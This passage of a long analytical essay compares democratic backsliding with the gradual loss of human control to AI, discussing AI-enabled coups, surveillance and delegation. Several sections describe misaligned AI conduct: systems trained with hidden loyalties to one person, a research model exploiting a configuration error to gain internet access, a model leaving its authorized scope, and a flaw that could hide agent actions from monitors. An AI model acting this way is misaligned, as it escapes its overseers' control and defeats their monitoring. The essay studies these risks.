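Some countries count as a success in one study and a failure in another. Nord and colleagues list Moldova as a U-turn from 2013 to 2022. Somer and McCoy say its recovery stalled, and V-Dem's data for 2025 show the country declining again. Sri Lanka is the only country where Somer and McCoy find a lasting recovery, but Bianchi and colleagues use it to illustrate how recoveries fail.

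### Why new governments keep the powers they inherit

Maithripala Sirisena won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2015 by promising to limit the office's powers, after ten years in which Mahinda Rajapaksa had expanded them. Rajapaksa's loyalists still ran many of the institutions that Sirisena wanted to reform. His coalition fell apart, and in 2018 he dismissed the prime minister and gave Rajapaksa the job. The move failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the next presidential election.

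Bianchi and colleagues see two common causes of relapse. Officials left over from the old government obstruct reform, as they have in Poland, and the new leaders want to stay in office and can use the powers they inherited to do so. Many coalitions that campaign for democracy include politicians who mainly want to win.

A hypothetical example shows when a government would give up such powers. Suppose that control of the electoral commission raises its chance of re-election from 50 to 60 percent, but that its opponents can use the commission against it if it keeps control and loses. Giving up control then makes sense only if the harm they could do is more than a quarter of what winning is worth to the government (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5). This assumes that the opponents couldn't retake control of the commission after winning. If they could, giving it up wouldn't protect the government, which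 would always do better to keep it. A new government therefore has more reason to restore a check if it can also make the check hard to remove.

Hakainde Hichilema had good reason to fear the powers he inherited as Zambia's president, because the previous government had charged him with treason in 2017 after he allegedly obstructed the president's motorcade. After he won the presidency in 2021, his government repealed a defamation law that his predecessor had exploited and let banned broadcasters return. But Carothers and Carrier report that police arrested opposition leaders for their online posts in 2023, and that the government still uses a 1955 public order law, which Hichilema had promised to reform, to control opposition gatherings. In late 2024 he dismissed three constitutional court judges. The 2026 *Democracy Report* by Nord and colleagues finds that Zambia is backsliding again,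 though it technically still qualifies as a U-turn.

Carothers and Carrier compare Zambia with Poland, Brazil and Senegal and find that recovery depends partly on how much of the damage the old leaders wrote into law. Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro constantly attacked the courts and the press but didn't manage to change the institutions much, so his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, could restore a good deal simply by ending the attacks and removing officers from government posts. Brazil's electoral court had also stayed independent, and in 2023 it barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030. In Poland, PiS had changed the laws and chosen the judges who would rule on any attempt to change them back.

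New leaders may lose interest in reform because voters don't necessarily reward it. Hichilema took over Zambia during a debt crisis, and Lula put welfare and the economy first in Brazil. Senegal elected a new president in March 2024, but V-Dem still counted it among the declining countries at the end of 2025. Of Zambia, Brazil, Senegal and Poland, only Brazil and Poland were clearly recovering by V-Dem's measure.

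Bianchi and colleagues add that foreign governments now do less to support democracy. Aid for democracy had reached more than $10 billion a year by 2015 but has since dropped substantially. Western governments also often keep quiet about abuses for fear of pushing a country towards China or Russia. This weaker support would help explain why recent recoveries have been short.

All these explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. To show that leftover officials or inherited powers cause relapses, researchers would have to find that countries where the recovery lasted had fewer of both. They can't do that yet because they have only Mali and Malawi to compare.

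### Wealth and competition between parties

Poverty may explain some of the relapses, since Mali, Malawi and Zambia are among the world's poorer countries. That would fit the argument of *Why Democracies Survive* about development and party competition. In a rich country, more people can earn a living without the government's favour, and more can pay for an independent newspaper or an opposition party. Where parties compete, voters who tire of an incumbent can choose someone else. If this is right, the high relapse rate since 1994 may be a poor predictor of what will happen in Poland or Hungary.

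In V-Dem's data, richer democracies are less likely to start declining, but once a decline has begun, wealth doesn't seem to make them more likely to survive it. Strong courts and longer experience of democracy do improve their chances. Hungary had an income well above the world average, but V-Dem has classified it as an autocracy since 2018.

V-Dem's brief finds that about 80 percent of declining democracies break down, but most of those in *Why Democracies Survive* survived. The findings most likely differ because the two studies count different declines. V-Dem includes only falls of at least 0.10, and many smaller declines presumably stop before reaching that threshold, so a study that includes them would find more survivors. Levitsky and Way argue in *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* that research on democratization has swung from extreme optimism in the 1990s to extreme pessimism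 today, and that this has led to misguided claims. Differing definitions of decline make it easy to find figures that support either outlook.

### Cumulative, self-reinforcing or irreversible?

Relapse rates can't directly show whether backsliding is cumulative, but some losses outlast the government that caused them, as with the loyalists who stayed in office in Sri Lanka and Poland. Most losses are not permanent, since 91 of the 98 U-turns restored or improved the country's electoral score, but repair is slow. The average country took about six years, including the years at its lowest score, to regain what it had lost in three.

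If backsliding is self-reinforcing, a country whose democracy has broken down once should be more likely to decline again. Twenty of the 44 countries that were declining in 2025 had been democratizing shortly before, a pattern V-Dem calls a "Bell-turn". The risk after a recovery also looks very high. Between 1994 and 2023, 64 declines began when the world had about 90 democracies, a risk of roughly 2 percent a year for each. For 14 of 16 recoveries to fail within five years, the yearly risk would have to be around 35 percent. Bianchi and colleagues count smaller falls, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

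A country's first breakdown may not have caused its second. Countries with weak courts and parties may keep moving between democracy and autocracy regardless of any earlier breakdown. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that U-turns may simply reflect volatility. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare recovered democracies with equally fragile ones that never broke down.

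Democracy has returned after about half of the breakdowns since 1994, so the claim that backsliding is irreversible is false as a general rule. The claim holds up better for long declines. V-Dem's brief found that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down during a decline of more than ten years had returned to its previous level. It called reversal after that point "close to impossible". This may be because captured checks protect the government, or because only strong governments last ten years.

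Fifteen months after the brief appeared, Hungarians voted out a government that had been in power for sixteen years. The election alone isn't an exception to the rule, which concerns whether a country regains its earlier level of democracy. Hungary's liberal democracy score fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, more than that of any other country still declining in 2025. It would have to gain all of that back to return to its 2009 level, whereas the average U-turn gained 0.27 on the less demanding electoral index.

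## How AI could reduce a ruler's need for people

South Korea's Constitutional Court later found that parliament was able to vote down martial law in December 2024 partly because soldiers and police carried out the president's orders half-heartedly. The constitution doesn't give soldiers the job of checking the president, but they acted as a check because he needed them to carry out his orders.

Rulers need soldiers to enforce their orders, officials to administer them, taxpayers to pay for them and informants to report who disobeys. In the 1970s the American political scientist Gene Sharp based a theory of nonviolent resistance on this dependence. He argued that a ruler's power disappears when enough people stop cooperating.

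Getting enough people to refuse is hard. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government jailed him and other units carried out the order. In Venezuela, the tribunal could overrule the elected parliament because the army and police accepted its rulings. Still, rulers take the risk of refusal seriously. Chávez, for example, purged the army after the 2002 coup and the state oil company after the strike.

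Governments' need for people's cooperation may also restrain them even when nobody refuses to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states provide mass schooling and allow broad political participation partly because they need capable and willing citizens. It adds that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. If AI could do these people's work, this check would weaken without any change in the law. The concern here is a human ruler using AI as a tool, not AI escaping human control.

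### Staff who would not refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, because the group would no longer need many people to cooperate. The group could be generals, the heads of an AI company, or an elected president and his aides.

The most direct danger is that AI workers replace staff who might refuse. Suppose a president wants to arrest the opposition's leaders on false charges and needs ten officials to do it. Each has a 10 percent chance of refusing or warning the press, and any one of them can stop the plan by doing so. The plan then succeeds 35 percent of the time. If AI does the work of seven of the ten, it succeeds 73 percent of the time. (A real president could often replace an official who refused, as the Chinese government replaced Xu.)

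AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A developer might train a system to secretly serve one person while behaving normally for everyone else. An army or ministry that adopted the system wouldn't know whose orders it would follow in a crisis. If the system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Finally, a few people could have access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. A government's opponents can normally hire lawyers and strategists about as good as its own. But they couldn't match a government whose AI was the equivalent of thousands of brilliant advisers if they had no comparable AI.

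Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies and governments to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones among several institutions. A system that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better check than a soldier who might obey out of fear. But backsliding governments often make their orders legal first. A system that followed the law as the courts interpret it would have enforced the Venezuelan tribunal's rulings against parliament, whereas a soldier can still refuse an order approved by a court the government controls.

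*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely on loyalty and sacrifice, which machines can only simulate, and they control people by threatening punishments that mean nothing to a machine. Autonomous systems might break the law or work against the regime, while the workers they replace become disaffected. The point about punishment is a good one, but a machine can serve a ruler without real loyalty as long as it obeys him, so the objection depends on how unpredictable the systems turn out to be.

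The argument about coups is a forecast that depends on AI being able to do many jobs, some of them physical, that no government has yet given it. Replacing much of an army or civil service would also take years and a lot of money, so parliaments and auditors would have time to object. But a government that had already captured parliament and the auditors would face little resistance. AI would therefore be most dangerous where ordinary staff refusing orders is one of the few checks left.

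### Oil money and AI money

Governments also need people's money. If taxes on work and spending supply 80 percent of a government's revenue, a general strike that halves those taxes costs it 40 percent of its income. If they supply only 20 percent, the same strike costs it 10 percent.

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so it depends less on its taxpayers. The idea goes back to a 1970 study of Iran. In the usual account, a ruler with oil money can dampen demands for democracy by keeping taxes low and spending high, and can keep the armed forces loyal by paying them well.

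*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends this reasoning to AI. If AI replaces most human labor, governments and companies will earn their income from AI systems instead of people, and spending on people's education and health will bring them little return. Drago and Laine expect incentives like those of a rentier state, but with far higher stakes.

Researchers disagree about whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it. The published version (2011) explains that earlier studies may have been misleading because they mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. Any lasting difference between oil producers and other countries could therefore look like an effect of oil.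 Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found an effect, but only since about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of these producers, and at five times the rate of countries that produced at least $500 worth per person. Haber and Menaldo had pointed out that most of the resource-reliant countries they studied became more democratic over time, but Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil became even more democratic.

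Their explanation for the timing is that a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept better contracts. The political scientist Lall, who handled missing data differently, also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy only after the nationalizations.

If oil money keeps autocrats in power, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on V-Dem's electoral index had risen by an average of 9 points out of 100, relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, and pro-democracy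 protests became more common.

Andersen and colleagues are cautious about calling this cause and effect. A political upheaval could both cut oil production and open the way to democracy, though they think such coincidences are unlikely to explain the result. The improvement also looks smaller in comparison with countries without oil. Countries whose oil production peaked after 1980 had been falling behind those countries before the peak, and afterward they mostly stopped falling further behind.

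The evidence favours an oil effect since about 1980, but it only partly supports the intelligence curse. The effect seems to depend on whether the government collects the money. If private companies keep most of the income from AI, a ruler may depend on those companies instead of on citizens. The companies' owners could then restrain or control him, but citizens might lose influence either way.

The oil research is also mainly about why dictatorships survive, not why democracies decline. Canada and the United States have been large oil producers for decades and have been democracies for most of that time. A country that already has competitive elections and independent courts when it starts receiving AI income might therefore be safer than the comparison with rentier states suggests.

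The comparison with oil states may understate the danger in one respect. Rulers with oil money have always needed soldiers, which is why they spend so much of it on the army. AI might both provide the income and replace some of the soldiers.

### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence of how AI affects political control comes from China in the 2010s, well before today's AI systems. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local police purchases of facial-recognition systems with reports of unrest. Its data covered 9,267 incidents and almost three million government contracts, according to MIT News.

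Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area. Places with a lot of the technology therefore also tended to have a lot of protest, which makes it hard to measure whether it worked. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local weather, such as rain or thunder, affected whether people elsewhere joined in. Beraja and colleagues used this to test whether weather that favoured protest led to less of it where police had already bought more facial recognition.

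Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the increase in protests caused by favourable weather was about a quarter smaller. AI bought by other government departments had no clear effect, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments. But the protest counts came from media reports, and police who are good at identifying protesters may also be good at keeping protests out of the news. Censorship is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the results were similar for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

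Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Of the findings in the data, this comes closest to showing that AI reduces a government's need for people.

The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after winning their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Unrest therefore led to purchases that helped suppress later unrest and paid for better technology. Beraja and colleagues describe this relationship as mutually reinforcing, but they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

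*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, separates the effect of cameras from that of facial recognition software. It uses 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras in Chinese cities, and compares their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and may have pushed some of it a few streets away. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets the police find organizers before a protest grows. But cities that buy facial recognition may also take other steps to prevent protests, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the one based on weather.

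A ruler may not need to replace people if those who remain stop using their own judgement. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and China's surveillance platform in Xinjiang. They found that human oversight was often written into the rules but failed because users didn't follow them, and that such weaknesses appeared in both democracies and autocracies. They chose well-documented systems in a few countries and didn't measure effects, so their study can't show how common the problem is or how much repression it causes.

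### What AI has not replaced

Protest in China has continued despite this technology. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, a project that has recorded a growing number of protests. In 2022, demonstrations against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship, and some protesters openly criticized the national leadership. The paper points out that surveillance doesn't remove the causes of protest, such as unpaid wages and seized land, and suggests that it may even increase distrust of the government.

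This is consistent with the earlier findings, because there might have been even more protests without facial recognition. But it shows that the technology is far from giving the government complete control. The Chinese state still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations to watch people.

Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps rulers most in countries that are still becoming authoritarian. China spent decades building a network of people to monitor its citizens, but another government can now buy part of that capacity ready-made. Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria, according to a March 2026 study cited in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). These figures indicate demand for the technology but don't measure how well it works for those governments.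 Such a system is hard to remove once installed, so a new government may inherit it along with the old one's other powers.

AI can also help a government's opponents and the institutions that check its power. Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, campaigned from prison before the 2024 election through speeches in an AI copy of his voice. After Venezuela's disputed election that year, journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news to hide their own identities from the police. Brazil's federal audit court uses software to search public tenders for signs of fraud far faster than human auditors could.

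These uses mostly help people find and spread information, which an opposition may already have. Venezuela's opposition could already prove with paper tally sheets that it had won the 2024 election, but it needed soldiers and officials to stop obeying Maduro. Better technology for journalists can only help with that indirectly, by giving soldiers and officials more reason to refuse.

No government is publicly known to have replaced the soldiers, officials or taxpayers it depends on with AI. Even the Chinese police departments that hired fewer people after buying facial recognition needed more desk staff to interpret the results. Those officers can leak what they see or refuse to act on it.

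## Is executive aggrandizement a good model for gradual loss of control to AI?

Executive aggrandizement is a fairly good model of why people might fail to resist gradual disempowerment, but a poor model of what they would lose and how they could get it back. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation. If a ruler replaced soldiers and officials with AI, people could still try to remove him, but gradual disempowerment could happen without any such ruler and without a sudden takeover by machines.

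### Why being needed might protect people

Kulveit and colleagues set out the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, so they pay wages. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them some reason to keep people healthy and willing. Cultures that ruined their own members tended not to last.

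AI could remove this need. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, predicts that machines will outcompete people at almost everything, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship. This can happen if companies and governments just keep choosing the cheaper or better option, even if no AI system seeks power.

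The last step of the argument is that a loss of control in one system makes the others harder to correct. Suppose AI takes over most office work in a country. The former office workers pay less tax and can no longer strike, so the government has less reason to listen when they ask for limits on AI. They can still vote, but AI systems write much of what they read about the issue. If the government does nothing, companies replace more workers, and the next group to complain has even less influence.

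Kulveit and colleagues support their argument about the state with examples from political history, including rentier states and the staffing of totalitarian security services. In a later defence of their paper, Kulveit added the example of the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he no longer decides how to spend them.

The British monarchy shows that an office can keep its formal authority after losing its power, but the monarchy didn't lose its power quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Kulveit and colleagues don't compare gradual loss of control to AI with the removal of checks by Orbán, Chávez and other elected leaders, so the weaknesses of that comparison don't count against their argument.

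### Small steps and late opposition

Elected executives remove checks in steps they can defend one at a time, and organizations can delegate to AI in the same way. In a made-up example, an official at a benefits office decides 20 claims a day, which gives her 24 minutes for each. The office buys an AI system that drafts the decisions for her to approve. Errors fall and people get their money sooner, so the office raises her quota to 100 claims a day and later to 300, which leaves her 96 seconds for each.

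The law still says that an official decides every claim, and each change helped the claimants. But the official can no longer check most of the drafts, and in a few years the office may have nobody who has ever decided a claim without AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how an institution loses some of its ability to exercise judgement each time it bypasses people. This could leave people with votes and formal authority but no way to contest what AI systems decide.

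Like a captured court, the official is a check that still exists on paper. But the judges Fidesz chose could have ruled against it and mostly didn't want to, whereas she may want to correct the system and be unable to. Replacing judges can restore a court's independence, but replacing her wouldn't help if her successor also had 96 seconds per claim.

Resistance also gets harder with time in both cases. When AI is only slightly better than human workers, few people can see the danger of delegating to it, and a company that refuses to do so loses customers to its rivals. Once the danger is obvious, a company that has delegated may no longer have the staff to do the work itself. This resembles Capoccia's paradox, in which defenders of democracy have the most tools when they agree least about using them.

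*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that is among the most detailed critiques of the hypothesis, argues that because the process is slow, people will understand the problem much better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. It concludes that sudden takeovers and AI-enabled coups deserve more attention now because they don't allow time for this.

The history of backsliding is a reason to doubt this. Some of Erdoğan's opponents voted for the 2010 constitutional package because they didn't yet see the threat, and Hungarians took sixteen years to remove Orbán. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over armed forces could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until people have ceded their authority. It adds that no formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Without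 one, people may argue about whether the problem has begun, much as opposition parties argue about whether democracy is in danger.

### Loss of control without anyone who intends it

Orbán deliberately weakened Hungary's Constitutional Court, but gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending to weaken a check. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Scheppele identifies autocratic legalism by looking for a sustained attack on the institutions that constrain a leader. That test would miss a loss of control that happened because a thousand offices each raised their officials' quotas to save money.

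Gradual loss of control to AI might be easier to stop because it has no leader who would pack the electoral commission to protect it. But that also leaves nobody to vote out. When Orbán lost office, Hungary removed the person who had ordered most of the changes. If a company's shareholders dismissed a chief executive for delegating too much to AI, the next one would face the same competitive pressure to delegate.

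Critics doubt that humans could all lose control to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI (systems that don't do what people want) or end with a few people holding most of the power. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and receive the income from AI. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax away more than half of it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

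If that is right, executive aggrandizement is a better model than it first appears, because somebody does end up in charge.

Kulveit's reply depends on whom a government's AI would obey. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and he expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight that. If it obeyed the institution, officials might approve decisions they hadn't really made. He also points out that property and taxes depend on the state. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but someone who lives entirely on shares or benefits has no other means of support if the state stops protecting them. Others who defend the hypothesis add that leaders may knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful now and hands control to AI later, and that those who refuse may fall behind.

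In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that even very smart people who follow the argument tend to turn it into a risk they already know. That may be true of many readers, but critics have also asked for a concrete account of how the heads of the American and Chinese governments would lose power while honest advisers were warning them, and the replies so far only sketch one. A concentration of power therefore seems likelier than leaders losing power, at least at first, though most people would lose their influence either way.

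### A new majority can't make people useful again

The biggest difference between backsliding and gradual disempowerment is that people lose legal checks in the first and the economic value of their work in the second. A later government can try to restore legal checks. In Hungary, Tisza removed five of the fifteen constitutional judges within months of taking office. But no law can make human work valuable again once machines do it better and more cheaply. Employers who need people's work have a reason to pay them whoever is in power. Without that need, parliament could still require companies to employ people or pay everyone an income, but those measures would last only as long as the government wanted to keep them.

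Backsliding governments still needed people's cooperation. Orbán needed a growing economy to pay for the benefits that kept voters loyal, and Maduro needed soldiers to enforce the tribunal's rulings. Elections, strikes and defections can work against such governments partly because of this need. If AI removed that need, people would have to rely on institutions alone, and Venezuela, Hungary and Poland show how a government can capture those.

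*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use. Like Drago and Laine, it compares a state that depends on AI income to oil states such as Venezuela, and concludes that parliaments must pass the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but a later majority can repeal an early safeguard, as Fidesz did with Hungary's four-fifths rule.

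People might not lose their usefulness all at once. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Those who work well with AI could become more valuable for a while, and would have little reason to join the people AI had already replaced. This would divide the opposition, as Haggard and Kaufman say gradual backsliding does.

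### Which of the forces that removed Orbán would remain?

Hungarians knew years in advance that they would have a chance to change their government in the 2026 election. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses how the law should treat AI agents, also relies on elections as a remedy, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Hungary shows how much one election can do, but the result counted only because officials reported it honestly and the civil service obeyed the winner. Venezuelans also voted in 2024, but officials did not report the result honestly. If a country's ministries ran on AI that a new government could neither understand nor replace, an election might change the ministers but little about how the ministries work.

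Delegation to AI also has no scheduled vote. Voters can raise it at a general election, but there it competes with issues such as pensions, hospitals and wars. Parliaments could set fixed dates for deciding whether to continue it by making permission to use AI in courts or ministries expire unless they renewed it, much as expiry dates could limit executive powers in the model by Howell and colleagues.

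| What helped to remove Orbán | Would it still work if AI did most jobs? |
|---|---|
| Falling living standards | Perhaps not, since people could grow richer while losing influence |
| An honest election on a fixed date | Only if the state still obeyed the winner |
| An insider who founded a rival party | Yes, but insiders might have less to take with them |
| EU money withheld from the government | Only if some powerful outsiders had delegated less |
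| Ways to reach voters despite captured media | Depends on who controls the AI that writes and selects the news |

Discontent may be the hardest of these to replace. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people could be permanently disempowered and still materially prosperous. Voters seldom throw out the government when they are getting richer, and they would have little reason to stop a process that was enriching them.

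Insiders can still defect. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, called for slower development. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Coxon could take knowledge and credibility with him, as Magyar did when he left Fidesz, but Coxon had no party or voters.

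A company should also find it easier to lose researchers as AI does more of the research, but it may find it harder to lose the people who supervise the AI. If a company ran tens of thousands of AI agents and only a few dozen employees understood how to control them, a walkout by those employees would seriously harm it.

Outside pressure is the least certain check. The EU could withhold money from Hungary because it was richer than Hungary and didn't share Orbán's interests. But countries competing over AI may punish a government for delegating too little to it rather than too much.

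### Would people accept it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, every feedback makes the danger worse, and there is little room for movements that form because people see what is happening. Luo and Przeworski's model of backsliding, in which the incumbent's advantage never shrinks, has the same weakness.

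Jedlička thinks the people AI displaces may organize better than earlier workers did, because many of them are highly skilled. His historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects the EU, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

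He also suggests that the fear of very advanced AI could transform politics before such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity". Governments might then halt the technology, or a conflict between people who depend on AI and people who oppose it might decide its future.

Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, as Jedlička acknowledges, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Evidence on facial recognition in China gives this assumption some support, though the technology hasn't ended protest there.

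Jedlička makes a good case that the process wouldn't be smooth, but not that people would win. By his own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, as Venezuela's 2002 coup attempt did. He also accepts that a gradual scenario could run for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and he doesn't claim to predict when resistance would succeed.

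### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This looks a little like an executive removing a limit on itself, and Anthropic could do it without a vote. But its reason was competition, and by September its chief executive was asking governments to regulate the industry and slow it down, which few backsliding leaders would do.

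Anthropic has also delegated much more of its own work to Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and it used Claude to produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude then investigated how people had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI had done. The ratings could be too high or too low. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would let them check the figures.

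AI does most of the monitoring too. In August about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Nobody could read them all, so this may be a sensible use of people's time. But if the automatic review consistently missed one kind of misbehaviour, the people reading those 50 transcripts would see no sign of it.

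Delegation can also stop, as it did at OpenAI. In September, one of the company's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after blocking internet access and fixing other weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

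A company that gives up time and revenue in this way still has some power to act. But the pause followed an escape, which is the kind of plain violation that Weingast thought would unite citizens. When delegation rises by a few percentage points a month, no single event is as plain a violation. The pause is therefore better evidence about whether companies can react to a sudden loss of control than about whether they would notice a gradual one.

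OpenAI also used AI to repair its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that people had missed, so delegating the search made the company safer. Outside checks still mattered, because in a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they hadn't verified this.

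### How to tell self-reinforcement from growth

Delegation to AI is growing quickly, at least at Anthropic. It is self-reinforcing only if handing over one task makes people more likely to hand over the next, or less able to take the first one back.

A steep rise in delegation isn't enough to show that delegation reinforces itself. Suppose the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve, with most tasks near the middle. If an AI system can do 1 percent of the tasks, and one step of improvement takes it to 26 percent, a second step of the same size takes it to about 85 percent. Delegation accelerates because the system has reached the difficulty level where most tasks are, and earlier delegation contributes nothing to the increase.

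A company could test whether delegation to AI reinforces itself by giving a new model to half its teams, chosen at random, three months before the rest. If the early teams still delegated more a few months after everyone had the model, their early delegation had led to more delegation later. This could be harmless, since they might just have had more practice. The company would also have to check whether they had become worse at correcting the AI.

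It could do that by planting errors in the AI's work and counting how many each group caught. If one group caught 80 percent and the other 60 percent, about 80 planted errors per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. It would take more if the same few reviewers saw most of the errors. This question is much easier to study than backsliding, because researchers can't choose at random which countries get captured courts.

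Companies could also hold regular days without AI, as they hold fire drills, and record how much work people get done. If a team that delegates half its tasks takes much more than twice as long to recover as one that delegates a quarter, taking work back is becoming disproportionately harder. Records of real attempts to take tasks back from AI would be even better evidence, if companies also published the failures.

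None of this would test the claim that a loss in one system weakens correction in the others. To support that claim, researchers would have to show, for example, that governments respond less to their citizens as AI supplies more of their revenue. Following the same countries over time, as Haber and Menaldo did with oil, would be better than comparing countries that differ in many other ways. Lobbying funded with money from earlier delegation would also be evidence if it defeated a bill to limit AI that would otherwise have passed.

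Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. If a ministry took an important task back from AI after ten years, that would be good evidence that it had not reached that point. Delegation is growing without reinforcing itself if organizations that delegate a lot can take work back about as easily as those that delegate little, or if each large transfer of work leads to stricter limits on the next.
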